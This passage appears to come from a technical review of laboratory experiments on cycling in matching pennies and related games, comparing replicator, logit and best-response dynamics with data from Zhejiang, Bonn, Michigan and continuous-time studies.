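Weiss and colleagues explain that, in a noisy system, the velocity at which probability circulates equals the systematic motion minus a diffusion term. Near a stable equilibrium, that term offsets the inward pull.

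If the velocity is 0.2 times the distance from the centre, it is tempting to read it as 0.2 radians per round and conclude that a lap takes 2π/0.2, or 31 rounds. But a rule that keeps a fraction ρ of the distance and turns the state by an angle θ each round produces a velocity of ρ sin θ times the distance. Many combinations give 0.2:

| Behaviour | Distance kept per round | Turn per round | Rounds per lap of the average path | Rounds per net turn in a large noisy group |
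|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed orbit, with negligible noise | 1 | 11.5° | 31 | 31 |
| Losers switch with probability 0.2 | 0.82 | 14° | 26 | 29 |
| Everyone chooses afresh, leaning slightly towards the best response | 0.20 | 90° | 4 | 20 |

The last column uses a normal approximation for the fluctuations. Its values differ from the lap time because the state jumps between different distances and angles, sometimes backwards.

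The time a model takes to complete one cycle cannot be compared directly with a number of rounds, because the replicator equations do not specify how much model time passes in one round. Xu and colleagues found that observed cycle frequencies rose with the predicted ones across games but did not equal them, and they could not explain the size of the gap.

### Data that would separate the models

Wang, Chen and Wang (2016), in *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data*, found that the fifteen models they compared mostly agreed on the direction of rotation and on slow movement near the rest point. To tell the models apart, they compared the speed and angular momentum at each state with those predicted by each model's equations. With noisy data, such a comparison should use simulated groups, because the measured velocity leaves out part of the systematic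 motion.

The decay of autocorrelation, the correlation between the state now and the state some rounds later, is evidence about damping. Under the switching rule, the autocorrelation after k rounds is ρ^k cos(kθ). With h = 0.2 it falls to −0.08 after half a lap, while on a closed orbit or limit cycle with little noise it would be close to −1. Boland, Galla and McKane (2008), in *How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise*, show that noise on a limit cycle still makes the timing drift, because the radius returns to its old value but nothing corrects a group that is ahead or behind. The correlation therefore fades there too, but slowly if the group is large. *Fluctuation-driven Turing patterns* (2010) describes work that used this contrast to classify wolverine cycles as probably noise-driven and the lynx and hare cycles in Canadian fur records as probably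 limit cycles.

Four subjects per role are too few for this test. Suppose that the probability of Heads swings between 42% and 58% on a regular limit cycle, and that each subject randomizes independently with that probability each round. Sampling noise then accounts for about 95% of the variance in the observed share, so the correlation never exceeds about 0.05. With 100 subjects per role, the maximum would be about 0.56.

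Group size also provides a test. The typical radius of a quasi-cycle shrinks as 1/√N. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* and Galla's (2009) *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* find that the same law applies in learning models to the number of moves that players observe before they adjust. Average angular momentum should therefore fall to a quarter when a group grows from four to sixteen subjects per role. Under the payoff-adjusted replicator dynamics, whose pull is weaker near the centre, a fourfold increase should reduce it only by about half once groups are large. On a limit cycle it should level off at a positive value. Closed orbits do not fix a radius in advance, but larger groups should drift away from their starting orbit more slowly. The spread of states alone is not enough for this comparison, because it also shrinks as 1/√N when subjects choose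 by tossing a coin.

Experimenters could also disturb a group and watch it recover, for example by having computer players take over one role and favour Heads for some rounds before the subjects resume. Under the switching rule with h = 0.2, a displacement of 0.25 would shrink to about 0.11 in four rounds while turning 56 degrees. Averaging over 40 groups would reduce the noise in each coordinate to about 0.04, low enough to see the movement. On closed orbits, the average path would keep circling at its new distance, and on a limit cycle it would return to the old radius instead of the centre. In both cases, differences in timing between groups would eventually blur the average.

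The spread of angular momentum can rule out a damped linear system. Weiss and colleagues calculate that in such a system, with normally distributed noise, the average angular momentum can never exceed the standard deviation of single observations. Noisy limit cycles can exceed this limit. Zia and colleagues contrast a predator–prey model, where nearly all observations have the same sign, with two coupled oscillators at different temperatures, where the average is only about a seventh of the standard deviation. A ratio of average to standard deviation above 1 in a large group would count against a noisy inward spiral of this kind, but a ratio below 1 would not rule out any of the models, since sampling noise alone can produce it.

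## Experiments in which groups play matching pennies

In experiments with population matching, groups rotate clockwise in matching pennies and in similar games. Bin Xu and Zhijian Wang, of Zhejiang University's Experimental Social Science Laboratory, took part in all the analyses of rotation described here. They ran one of the experiments, and the other data come from Bonn and Michigan, where researchers had collected them to test theories of average play.

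### The standard game

Xu and Wang ran twelve sessions of 300 rounds, each with four subjects per role and random rematching in every round. The winner of a round earned 5 and the loser nothing. The average state was (0.510, 0.490), so each role's average was one percentage point from an even split between the two sides of the coin.

Xu and Wang also counted the visits to each of the 25 possible states, and the counts are close to those expected if every subject chose by tossing a coin. Coin tossing would put about 503 of the 3,576 recorded rounds at the centre and 56 at the four corners combined, and the observed counts were 485 and 63. The variance of x was 0.0634 and that of y was 0.0643, against 0.0625 for coin tossing.

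Average velocities point clockwise around the square and grow with distance from the mean state, with a slope of 0.276. Excluding the centre, the angle between velocity and radius averages 89 degrees, with a 95% confidence interval of 86 to 93. Together, the slope and the spread of states imply an average angular momentum of about 0.15 per round. If players chose by coin toss, the standard error over twelve sessions would be about 0.006, so chance cannot explain the rotation. Xu and Wang's tests are less reliable because they use the 25 states as the sample instead of the twelve independent sessions.

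Such velocities fit both closed orbits and damped spirals, but the spread of states helps somewhat to distinguish them. Suppose the probability of Heads followed a regular cycle and each subject randomised independently with that probability. The cycle would then add to the variance of x and y. The observed variance is only slightly higher than coin tossing would produce, which leaves room for a swing of at most about 10 percentage points either side of one half. A cycle of that size would produce an angular momentum of no more than about 0.05, so the rotation must come largely from subjects reacting to the particular coins they saw.

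Even if winners sometimes switch too, the switching rule from the previous section would produce the same frequencies as players who toss coins, and velocities at right angles to the radius. In that case, the slope equals the switching rate after a loss minus the switching rate after a win, so a gap of nearly 30 percentage points would account for Xu and Wang's result. Under this model, the average path keeps at most 77% of its distance from the centre each round, so a very large group that moved away from the centre would return more than 90% of the way within ten rounds. Testing the model would require data on individual subjects' choices.

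### Twelve games in Bonn

Selten and Chmura (2008) collected a much larger dataset for *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*. They recruited 864 students at the University of Bonn, mostly in economics or law, and divided them into 108 groups with four subjects per role. Each group played a single game for 200 rounds with random rematching. Subjects knew both players' payoffs and learned the opponent's choice and payoff after each round, but could not take notes. They earned about €24 on average for a session of one and a half to two hours.

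The twelve games have the same loop of best responses as matching pennies but unequal payoffs. Calling the first action in each role Heads, game 1 has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Heads** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Row plays Tails** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

The row player gains 1 from matching on Heads but 10 from matching on Tails, so the column player must choose Heads 10 times out of 11 to keep the row player indifferent. The equilibrium is (0.09, 0.91).

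In a pilot game whose payoffs did not add up to a constant, many subjects reported trying to cooperate. Selten and Chmura therefore made six of the twelve games constant-sum, so that players could not both gain by cooperating, and ran each of these with twelve groups. They paired each with a game that adds a fixed amount to some payoffs without changing any best response, so the two games have the same Nash equilibrium. They ran each of these second games with six groups.

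Selten and Chmura wanted to know which theory best predicts average play. Apart from Nash equilibrium, they tested four:

- **Quantal response equilibrium**, with the same sensitivity to payoffs in all games.
- **Action-sampling equilibrium**, in which players best-respond to a sample of seven past actions from the other side.
- **Payoff-sampling equilibrium**, in which players compare six sampled payoffs from each of their own actions and choose the action with the higher total.
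- **Impulse balance equilibrium**, in which the payoffs that a player forgoes by choosing Heads balance those forgone by choosing Tails. Losses count double, measured against the payoff that the player could have secured with a fixed action.

Nash equilibrium predicted play poorly in the most lopsided games. In game 1, column players chose Heads 69% of the time, whereas equilibrium predicts 91% and impulse balance predicts 58%. In its companion, game 7, they chose Heads only 56% of the time. When equilibrium play was closer to an even split, as in game 6, all five theories were nearly right. Erev, Roth and Slonim (2016), in *Minimax across a population of games*, also found that behaviour in randomly sampled constant-sum games was closer to equilibrium when the equilibrium was closer to equal probabilities, in both early and late rounds.

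Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash. The difference between the first two was not significant.

### The dispute over the ranking

Three years later, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) reanalysed the study's data and corrected some errors in a comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*. Nash equilibrium still fitted worst, but the other four theories performed about equally well.

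The quantal response model's predictions depend heavily on how its sensitivity parameter is fitted. Selten and Chmura had estimated it at 8.84, which makes players so responsive that the predictions almost match Nash equilibrium. At that value, the model predicts that column players in game 1 choose Heads 88% of the time. A sensitivity of 1 gives 63%, much closer to the observed 69%. The estimates in the reanalysis, which covered several data sets, ranged from 0 to 3.62.

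Brunner and colleagues also argued that impulse balance succeeded because it gives losses double weight. In other experiments, the rival theories outperformed impulse balance once they too included loss aversion.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) replied in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*. They accepted the corrections and expressed regret for the errors, but disputed some of the conclusions. In their new tests, all four alternatives beat Nash equilibrium, in both the constant-sum games and the others. The two sampling theories also beat quantal response over all games, and quantal response beat none of the other three. They said the argument about loss aversion rested on a single matching pennies game by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey. In their own twelve games, adding loss aversion made Nash equilibrium and both sampling theories fit worse.

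They also complained that the fitted parameters varied widely between data sets, with the best sample size for action sampling ranging from 1 to 12. Brunner and colleagues considered a theory without free parameters less suitable for empirical work. Selten and colleagues preferred such a theory because it makes its predictions before anyone has seen the data.

The dispute did not overturn the finding that Nash equilibrium predicts average play worst. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists the 2011 comment as the study's only reproduction in its entry *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*. The comment reanalysed the same choices and did not test new subjects. *Generalized impulse balance* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2014) reports experiments on 26 games with three actions per role, and its extended version of impulse balance came closer to the data than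 Nash equilibrium in all of them.

Under the logit dynamic, the estimated sensitivity also determines how fast cycles die out. In game 6, at a sensitivity of 1, each lap around the rest point reduces the distance from it to about 9% of its previous value. Even at 3.62, the largest estimate, each lap roughly halves the distance. If the logit dynamic describes these subjects, their cycles should fade quickly unless chance keeps restarting them.

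### Rotation in the Bonn data

Xu and colleagues reanalysed the Bonn data by counting net turns around the Nash equilibrium. They found clockwise rotation in all twelve games, with averages from 1.3 to 12 net turns over 200 rounds. The table gives the constant-sum game of each pair first. Its last two columns give the number of turns the two replicator models predict if one round counts as one unit of time.

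| Games | Equilibrium | Average play | Observed net turns | Standard replicator | Payoff-adjusted replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 7 | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.08, 0.69) / (0.14, 0.56) | 3.2 / 1.3 | 29 | 3.2 / 3.1 |
| 2 / 8 | (0.18, 0.73) | (0.22, 0.53) / (0.25, 0.59) | 4.0 / 4.7 | 60 | 9.3 / 8.4 |
| 3 / 9 | (0.27, 0.91) | (0.20, 0.79) / (0.25, 0.83) | 2.8 / 2.3 | 45 | 6.4 / 5.9 |
| 4 / 10 | (0.36, 0.82) | (0.29, 0.74) / (0.37, 0.70) | 5.9 / 6.3 | 65 | 11.8 / 10.7 |
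| 5 / 11 | (0.36, 0.73) | (0.33, 0.66) / (0.33, 0.65) | 8.2 / 12.0 | 75 | 16.8 / 14.7 |
| 6 / 12 | (0.45, 0.64) | (0.45, 0.60) / (0.44, 0.60) | 10.1 / 9.0 | 84 | 21.4 / 17.6 |

Rotation was significant in every game except game 9 (p = 0.09). The evidence is weaker for the lopsided games, because rotation in games 1 to 4 was no longer significant when Xu and colleagues used only half of the groups that had played the constant-sum games. Taking the twelve games together, they found no difference in rotation between the first and second hundred rounds. The frequencies are similar to the 0.029 turns per round, or nearly 6 turns in 200 rounds, that Xu and colleagues measured in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

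#### What the count misses

Xu and colleagues print each equilibrium's coordinates in reverse order, so game 1 appears at (0.91, 0.09). Their own formula gives (0.09, 0.91), as do Selten and Chmura. Xu and colleagues must have used the correct point in their counts, because row players chose Heads only 8% of the time in game 1 and play would almost never have crossed a line near the right edge of the square. The correct line runs from the equilibrium down to the bottom of the square, near the left edge.

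In all twelve games, column players chose Heads less often than in equilibrium, so average play lies below the equilibrium point around which Xu and colleagues counted turns. A small turn around average play can then cross the counting line twice, leftwards below the average and rightwards above it, and the two crossings cancel. In game 1, a turn counts only if its upper crossing is above 0.91, which requires nearly all the column players to choose Heads at once. In game 6, average play is close to the equilibrium and the problem is much smaller. The method therefore probably understates rotation most in the lopsided games. Selten and Chmura's replication data are public, so the turns could be recounted around average play to measure the understatement.

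#### Frequencies and the distance from the centre

Xu and colleagues then compared observed and predicted frequencies across the games. Both replicator models predicted the differences between games well, and the payoff-adjusted model did slightly better. But the slope from regressing observed on predicted frequencies was only 0.157 for the standard model and 0.519 for the payoff-adjusted model. A slope of 1 would mean that the differences between games were as large as predicted.

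The low slopes are not strong evidence against either model, because it is unknown how much model time one round represents. The standard replicator's slope also depends on the unit in which the experimenters express the payoffs. The payoff-adjusted rule's slope does not, but it could be low simply because people revise their choices about half as often as the model assumes.

The good correlations are also weak evidence for the models. Xu and colleagues warn that the match could be a coincidence, since the distance between the equilibrium and the centre of the square predicts the observed frequencies about as well. Across twelve games, the distance and the standard replicator each account for about 78% of the variance in observed frequency, and the payoff-adjusted replicator for about 80%. They say they do not know why the distance matters.

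The design of the games explains part of the puzzle. In each role, the gain from switching against one opposing action and the gain from switching against the other add up to 11 in all twelve games. The standard replicator's frequency near the equilibrium is then

11√(x*(1 − x*)y*(1 − y*))/2π,

which depends only on where the equilibrium lies. It is highest at the centre and falls towards the edges. No regression on these data could separate the replicator's prediction from some other effect of position, such as the undercounting in lopsided games.

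Comparing the two games in each pair avoids this problem, because they share an equilibrium. The payoff-adjusted replicator predicts slower rotation in the second game of every pair, where average payoffs are higher. The observed rotation was slower in three pairs and faster in the other three. It was clearly faster in one of these, with 8.2 turns in game 5 and 12.0 in game 11. This is the only comparison that holds the equilibrium's position fixed, and it does not support the payoff adjustment, though six groups per game is a small sample for detecting differences of around 10%.

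#### The radius test

Xu and colleagues also found no significant change in the radius of the cycles between the first and second halves of the sessions, which they took as support for both models. They derived the prediction of a constant radius from the linearised equations, so it holds only to first order for the payoff-adjusted rule. Under that rule, every path that starts inside the square spirals into the equilibrium in the six constant-sum games, as it does in matching pennies.

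The spiral need not be slow. In game 6, if one round counts as one unit of time, a path that starts 0.25 from the equilibrium would be roughly 0.1 away after 100 rounds, so a large population following this rule should fail the test of constant radius. But in a group with four subjects per role, random choice alone scatters each coordinate by about 0.25, which would hide the shrinkage.

The measure is also too imprecise to confirm a constant radius. In game 1 it fell from 0.035 in the first half to 0.018 in the second, and even a drop that large was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

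Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental games*, compared four learning models on the twelve games, testing whether they reproduce average behaviour and predict individual choices from round to round. A stricter test on the same data would be to simulate groups that follow each model and check whether they rotate as often as the subjects did.

### Minimax play in Michigan

In two-player zero-sum games, each player's mixed equilibrium strategy is also their minimax strategy, the mix that secures the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001) tested John von Neumann's minimax theory in the laboratory in *Does Minimax Work?* and found support for it.

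Selten and Chmura objected that Binmore and colleagues had not compared minimax with any rival theory, which makes it hard to judge how good the fit was. They also objected that only one of the games in that study had two actions per role and a fully mixed equilibrium, and that each subject played seven games in succession, so experience from one game could carry over to the next.

Wang and Xu used the same data to look for rotation. The data come from 13 groups of University of Michigan students, with six students in each role. Each group played 825 rounds over seven games. The first two games were for practice, and the others lasted 150 rounds each, according to Selten and Chmura. Wang and Xu reduced games with larger payoff tables to companion games with two actions per role. Their measure sums the angular momentum over a game in coordinates that are not doubled, unlike u and v. On this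 scale, a smooth lap at a distance of 0.25 from the centre adds about 0.39.

| Game | Equilibrium | Predicted rotation | Average total rotation | Groups that rotated as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1/6, 5/6) | counterclockwise | 1.07 | 13 of 13 |
| 4 | pure actions | none | 0.07 | – |
| 5 | (1/6, 2/3) | counterclockwise | 1.07 | 13 of 13 |
| 6 | (1/3, 1/3) | clockwise | 1.96 | 13 of 13 |
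| 7 | (2/5, 2/5) | clockwise | 2.28 | 13 of 13 |

If players chose independently with fixed probabilities, each group would be equally likely to rotate either way in each game. The chance that all 52 results would match the prediction would then be 1 in 2⁵², or less than one in four quadrillion. Eleven of the 13 groups also rotated as predicted in the second practice game, which had the same equilibrium as game 6. In game 4, where both players should settle on fixed actions, the same people showed no significant rotation.

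The same groups turned counterclockwise in game 5 and clockwise in game 6. A habit that produces rotation whatever the payoffs, such as a tendency to alternate, would not explain this reversal.

Wang and Xu conclude that the data are inconsistent with minimax play, under which there would be no rotation. Their conclusion is compatible with Binmore and colleagues' support for minimax if average choices were close to the minimax proportions but each choice depended on what had just happened. Binmore and colleagues had noticed spirals in the paths of some sessions.

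Wang and Xu also predicted how strongly groups would rotate in each game. They rescaled the payoffs so that each role's incentives had the same total size, and used the replicator's eigenvalues as their prediction. The eigenvalues are 0.139, 0.176, 0.222 and 0.240 in games 3, 5, 6 and 7. Observed rotation follows nearly the same order, although games 3 and 5 are tied. Wang and Xu stress that their rescaling is only a suggestion that needs more testing.

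It has the same weakness as the comparison in the Bonn data. After the rescaling, the eigenvalue equals √(x*(1 − x*)y*(1 − y*)), so it again depends only on the position of the equilibrium. The state also varies more by chance when the equilibrium is near the centre. Groups that favoured the better action equally strongly in every game would therefore show more rotation in games 6 and 7 than in games 3 and 5, whether or not they followed replicator dynamics.

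Some groups rotated consistently more than others. Over the four games, the least responsive group had 0.62 times the average rotation for each game, and the most responsive had 1.56 times. A test rejected the hypothesis that all groups were alike (p < 0.05). Models that give everyone the same rule therefore leave out a source of variation, and an experiment with only a few groups may overstate or understate the typical strength of a cycle.

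The Michigan groups had six subjects per role, compared with four in Xu and Wang's experiment. If chance sustains the rotation, the average angular momentum should be smaller in larger groups. On the scale used for the standard game, it is about 0.06 per round in game 7 and about 0.15 in Xu and Wang's sessions. The difference is in the expected direction, but the switching model predicts a fall only to 0.10 from group size alone. The two experiments also used different payoffs and subjects, so testing the idea would require an experiment that varies only group size.

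## Experiments in continuous time and the role of timing

In the Zhejiang, Bonn and Michigan experiments, all subjects chose at the same moment in every round. The differential equations instead describe populations in which only a few people revise their choices at any moment. Experimenters can come closer to this by letting subjects change their action whenever they like and paying them by the second. Most such experiments use games other than matching pennies, so their results may reflect the game as well as the timing.

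### Rock-paper-scissors with continuous revision

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, had groups of eight play for periods of 180 seconds. Each subject earned a payoff against the average choice of the other seven. The screen showed a triangle with one action at each corner, coloured to show what every possible mix would earn, and subjects clicked on the mix they wanted. The experiment varied how their choices took effect:

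- **Slow:** the subject's mix moved gradually towards the click, taking ten seconds to get from one corner to another.
- **Instant:** the mix jumped to the click at once.
- **Discrete, mixed:** each period had 20 rounds of nine seconds, and subjects chose a mix for each round.
- **Discrete, pure:** the same rounds, but subjects could choose only a single action.

Unlike matching pennies, these games have one population and three actions, and changing the payoff sizes can make the equilibrium attract or repel play. Cason and colleagues used three payoff tables with the same equilibrium, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). In the stable game, a win brings 30 or 60 points more than a tie and a loss brings only 6 or 12 fewer. Paths under the best-response dynamic spiral into equilibrium, as in matching pennies. The unstable game swaps these sizes, and paths approach a triangular limit cycle like the one in Shapley's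 game. The reversed game mirrors the unstable one, so its cycle should run the other way.

The table gives averages per period. As in cycle counting, a crossing occurs when play crosses a line from the equilibrium to the edge. The rotation index is the net number of crossings divided by the total number. The last column gives the average squared distance from equilibrium.

| Game | Choices | Crossings as predicted | Opposite crossings | Rotation index | Squared distance |
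|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | slow | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.014 |
| Stable | instant | 24.1 | 5.8 | 0.64 | 0.039 |
| Stable | discrete, mixed | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.048 |
| Stable | discrete, pure | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.093 |
| Unstable | slow | 8.3 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.044 |
| Unstable | instant | 30.3 | 1.9 | 0.89 | 0.112 |
| Unstable | discrete, mixed | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.089 |
| Unstable | discrete, pure | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.129 |
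| Reversed | slow | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.048 |

Rotation was significant in every treatment except the two discrete versions of the stable game. It also changed direction in the reversed game, as the models predict.

The adjustment speed set by the software had a large effect on how fast groups cycled. With slow adjustment, groups completed a net cycle about every 21 seconds in all three games. With instant adjustment, a net cycle took about 10 seconds in the stable game and about 6 in the unstable one.

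Cycles were larger in the unstable game than in the stable game under all four ways of choosing. They were always smaller than the best-response dynamic's triangular cycle, which has an average squared distance of 0.187. The replicator dynamics predict that cycles in the unstable games grow until they reach the edges. A logit dynamic with low sensitivity to payoffs predicts cycles of roughly the observed size. Average play was also closer to the average over a cycle than to equilibrium. In the unstable game with instant adjustment, subjects used the three actions 25%, 32% and 44% of the time, compared with 24%, 31% and 45% over the triangular cycle. In matching pennies the cycle average equals the equilibrium, so average play cannot distinguish between them.

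#### Why cycles persisted in the stable game

Cason and colleagues did not expect lasting cycles in the stable game. In 22 of the 24 continuous-time blocks of five periods, cycles were smaller in the last period than in the first. But even in later periods, groups playing the stable game remained about 0.10 from equilibrium.

They explain the pattern by noisy best responses overshooting when steps are too large. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the equilibrium of the stable game is stable only if each step covers less than 30% of the way to the noisy best response. They ranked the four ways of choosing from smallest to largest effective step: slow, instant, discrete mixed and discrete pure. The distance from equilibrium rises in this order in the stable game, and with one exception in the unstable game. They worked out this prediction only after collecting the data.

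Step size does not easily explain the stable game's rotation in the slow version, which was the most regular even though the steps were smallest. Chance is a more plausible cause. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the logit dynamic removes about 99% of a small displacement per lap, but eight people clicking at different moments keep creating new displacements.

Chance also accounts for much of the distance from equilibrium in the discrete version with single actions. If eight people drew their actions independently from the equilibrium mix, the average squared distance would be 0.078, compared with the 0.093 observed in the stable game.

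### Why two studies disagree about rounds

Cason and colleagues concluded that play in rounds produces weak cycles or none, and asked whether cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously. Xu and colleagues concluded that they do not. Their twelve groups of six cycled at a frequency of 0.029 turns per round, averaging 3.3 net turns in the first 150 rounds and 5.3 in the next 150.

The number of rounds explains much of the disagreement. Cason and colleagues had six groups for each version, with 100 rounds per group in blocks of 20. After 100 rounds, the twelve groups in the other study had averaged only 1.1 net turns, which did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.34). Over 300 rounds, their totals ranged from 25 turns in the predicted direction to 5 in the opposite direction, and three of the twelve were negative. An experiment with six groups could easily fail to detect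 a cycle this weak.

Where Cason and colleagues found rotation in rounds with single actions, it was about as fast as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Play in the unstable game made 0.7 net turns over 19 moves, or one turn every 27 moves, compared with one every 34 rounds for Xu and colleagues.

The two studies also differed in information and matching. Cason and colleagues paid subjects according to how their choices did against the whole group, and showed them the payoffs implied by the group's last choices. Xu and colleagues matched subjects in random pairs and showed them only their own opponent's action and their own payoff. The game in Xu and colleagues also lies between the stable and unstable games, because a win pays more than a tie by the same amount that a tie pays more than a loss. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot isolate the effect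 of feedback or of matching. The effect of timing is clearer because Cason and colleagues varied it while keeping the display the same.

Xu and colleagues explained their result with a logit rule under which all six players make a new choice in every round, in response to the group's last choices. With a sensitivity of 0.20, the rule reproduced both the frequency of cycles and how often each state occurred. Xu and colleagues describe the model as phenomenological because their subjects did not know the group's last choices.

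Under this rule, the equilibrium is strongly stable. Near the centre, each round rotates a displacement by 90 degrees and shrinks it to 12% of its size. The normal approximation used earlier for noisy groups gives one net turn every 35 rounds, almost exactly the observed figure. In the fitted model, the lasting rotation is therefore a quasi-cycle sustained by random noise.

### Matching pennies in continuous time

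*Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Stephenson, 2018) studies the game closest to matching pennies. Ten attackers and ten defenders choose between two targets. A defender earns M times the share of attackers who choose the same target, and an attacker earns M times the share of defenders who choose the other one. Each player also earns C times the share of their own group choosing the same target. If C is zero, the game is matching pennies between two populations, with the defenders in the row role. A positive C pushes the state outwards because it rewards players for following their own group.

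Whatever the value of C, as long as it is smaller than M, the only equilibrium is an even split in both roles. Standard criteria for evolutionary stability call this equilibrium neutrally stable when C is zero and unstable for any positive C. Under the logit dynamic, the size of C matters. If η is the level of noise in people's choices, the eigenvalues at the centre are

C/(2η) − 1 ± iM/(2η),

so the state spirals inwards if C is less than 2η and outwards if it is more. Under the best-response dynamic, any positive C gives a limit cycle with four corners. With k = C/M, these corners lie at a distance of k/√(1 + k²) from the centre, measured in x and y.

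The table compares these predictions with the average distances from equilibrium in the experiment. The logit predictions use η = 0.6, the noise level Stephenson estimated from the subjects' choices.

| Treatment | M | C | Best-response cycle, corners | Logit, average distance | Observed average distance | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero coordination | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.84 |
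| Weak coordination | 4.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.86 |
| Strong coordination | 2.60 | 2.40 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.226 | 0.94 |

Subjects could change their mix at any time during eight periods of 40 seconds. They saw what each action currently paid, but not what others chose or earned, so they could not copy successful members of their own group. The rotation in this experiment therefore did not depend on imitation.

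Weak coordination made no significant difference to the distance from equilibrium (p = 0.54), while strong coordination more than tripled it. The logit dynamic explains this pattern, but the stability criteria do not, because they put the weak and strong treatments in the same class. The logit dynamic predicts that small cycles shrink to about 22% of their distance from equilibrium on each lap with zero coordination and 27% with weak coordination, so these two treatments should look alike. With strong coordination, it predicts that small cycles grow.

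The weak treatment provides less evidence about the best-response dynamic, because the predicted cycle is too small to notice among the observed fluctuations. In the strong treatment, that dynamic greatly overstates the size of the cycle, and the logit dynamic also predicts nearly twice the observed distance, even though its noise level was estimated from the same data. Stephenson also found that subjects often switched to the action that currently paid less, which the best-response dynamic rules out.

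With no coordination, play stayed much closer to equilibrium than in the experiments with rounds. If ten people per role had each tossed a coin between the two targets, they would have been about 0.20 from the centre on average, three times the observed distance. Subjects could stay closer because they chose mixes directly, which avoided the sampling error of coin tosses. The rotation was also easier to see. The index of 0.84 means that roughly nine crossings in ten went in the majority direction.

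Stephenson's experiment is good evidence that play in matching pennies cycles in continuous time, but it does not support closed orbits. With so much damping in the estimated model, the cycles in the zero treatment must come from subjects' continuing errors and revisions. The statistical tests are weaker than they look because Stephenson counts each period as an observation, although only two groups played each treatment. Stephenson also ran no version in rounds, so a comparison with Xu and Wang's matching pennies sessions confounds timing with group size, display and available choices.

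### One population or two

How players are matched can matter as much as when they choose. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this with a game in which each player prefers to do the opposite of the opponent. Hawk earns 15 against Dove and nothing against Hawk, while Dove earns 3 against Hawk and 9 against Dove. Unlike in matching pennies, best responses do not cycle. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which one player plays Hawk and the other Dove, and a mixed equilibrium in which both play Hawk two-thirds of the time.

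In the Hawk-Dove game, the mixed equilibrium is stable if everyone belongs to a single population. With two populations it is a saddle, and play should move towards a state in which one population plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. Eight groups, nearly all with twelve subjects, played ten 120-second periods under each kind of matching. The payoffs and the screen were the same under both, and subjects knew that there were two kinds of matching but not which one was in use.

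With one population, the share of Hawks reached about two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, the difference between the groups' shares of Hawks grew to about 0.60 by the end of a period. Under one-population matching the difference was 0.23, close to the 0.21 expected by chance. Separation was incomplete, since one or two people in the Dove group still played Hawk and about one in the Hawk group still played Dove.

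Two of the experiment's findings apply to matching pennies, although it provides no evidence on rotation. First, changing how subjects were matched changed the dynamics even though payoffs stayed the same, which supports treating the two roles as separate populations. Second, subjects chose best responses more often when the incentive was larger. The rate stayed around 60% with one population, where both actions soon paid almost the same, and rose to about 80% with two. The two actions also pay almost the same near the equilibrium of matching pennies, so people's choices there should be just as noisy, in line with the logit dynamic.

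Continuous revision probably helped the two populations' play separate. Oprea and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Friedman with 10 to 16 rounds per game, in which two-population play came within one person of the predicted outcome in only 14% of cases. The two experiments also differed in payoffs and information, so timing may not be the only reason for the different results.

Their design would also suit the test suggested earlier, in which experimenters displace a matching pennies group and watch it recover. A computer gave each subject a random action at the start of every period, which moved the group to a new state. When the group started on the same side as in the previous period, it ended there about 90% of the time. When it started on the opposite side, it returned to the previous period's side only about half the time.

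### Steering play and choosing from a range

Several studies from Zhejiang University extend the analysis to larger games. In *Theory and Experiment of Dynamic Structure in Four-strategy Game* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), groups of six played 1,000 rounds with random matching, with eight groups for each of two payoff tables. Play in a game with four actions can rotate in six planes, one for each pair of actions. The replicator equations predict no rotation in one of these planes, and the data fit this for both payoff tables (p = 0.60 and 0.22). Simulated players using a logit rule rotated about as strongly as the subjects. Those using the replicator rule rotated less than a tenth as strongly, and those using its payoff-adjusted version at least ten times as strongly. The strength of rotation in the simulations depends on how many players revise at a time, so the pattern across planes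 is better evidence than the strength.

Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, deliberately changed the stability of an equilibrium. Their game has five actions and two equilibria. One equilibrium mixes three actions in a rock-paper-scissors pattern, and the other mixes the remaining two. After each round, a computer added a reward or tax that depended on the group's choices. Under the replicator dynamics, the cycle around the three-action equilibrium has eigenvalues −1/3 ± 0.58i, and the payments add a chosen number b to the real part, so the equilibrium should become unstable once b exceeds 1/3.

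Groups of five played sessions of 360 two-second rounds at five values of b. At b = −0.8, −0.4 and 0, play gathered around the three-action equilibrium and rotated. At 0.4 and 0.8, it moved to the other equilibrium and stopped rotating. At b = −0.8, the replicator dynamics would remove nearly all of a displacement within one cycle, so the rotation there must again come from chance.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because the results appear in graphs without significance tests and the 40 sessions come from at most six groups, each of which played eight. Subjects received between 50 and 250 yuan according to their rank, so they gained by beating the others, not simply by earning points. The method could still be useful for matching pennies, where Stephenson's coordination payment also adds to the real part of the eigenvalues.

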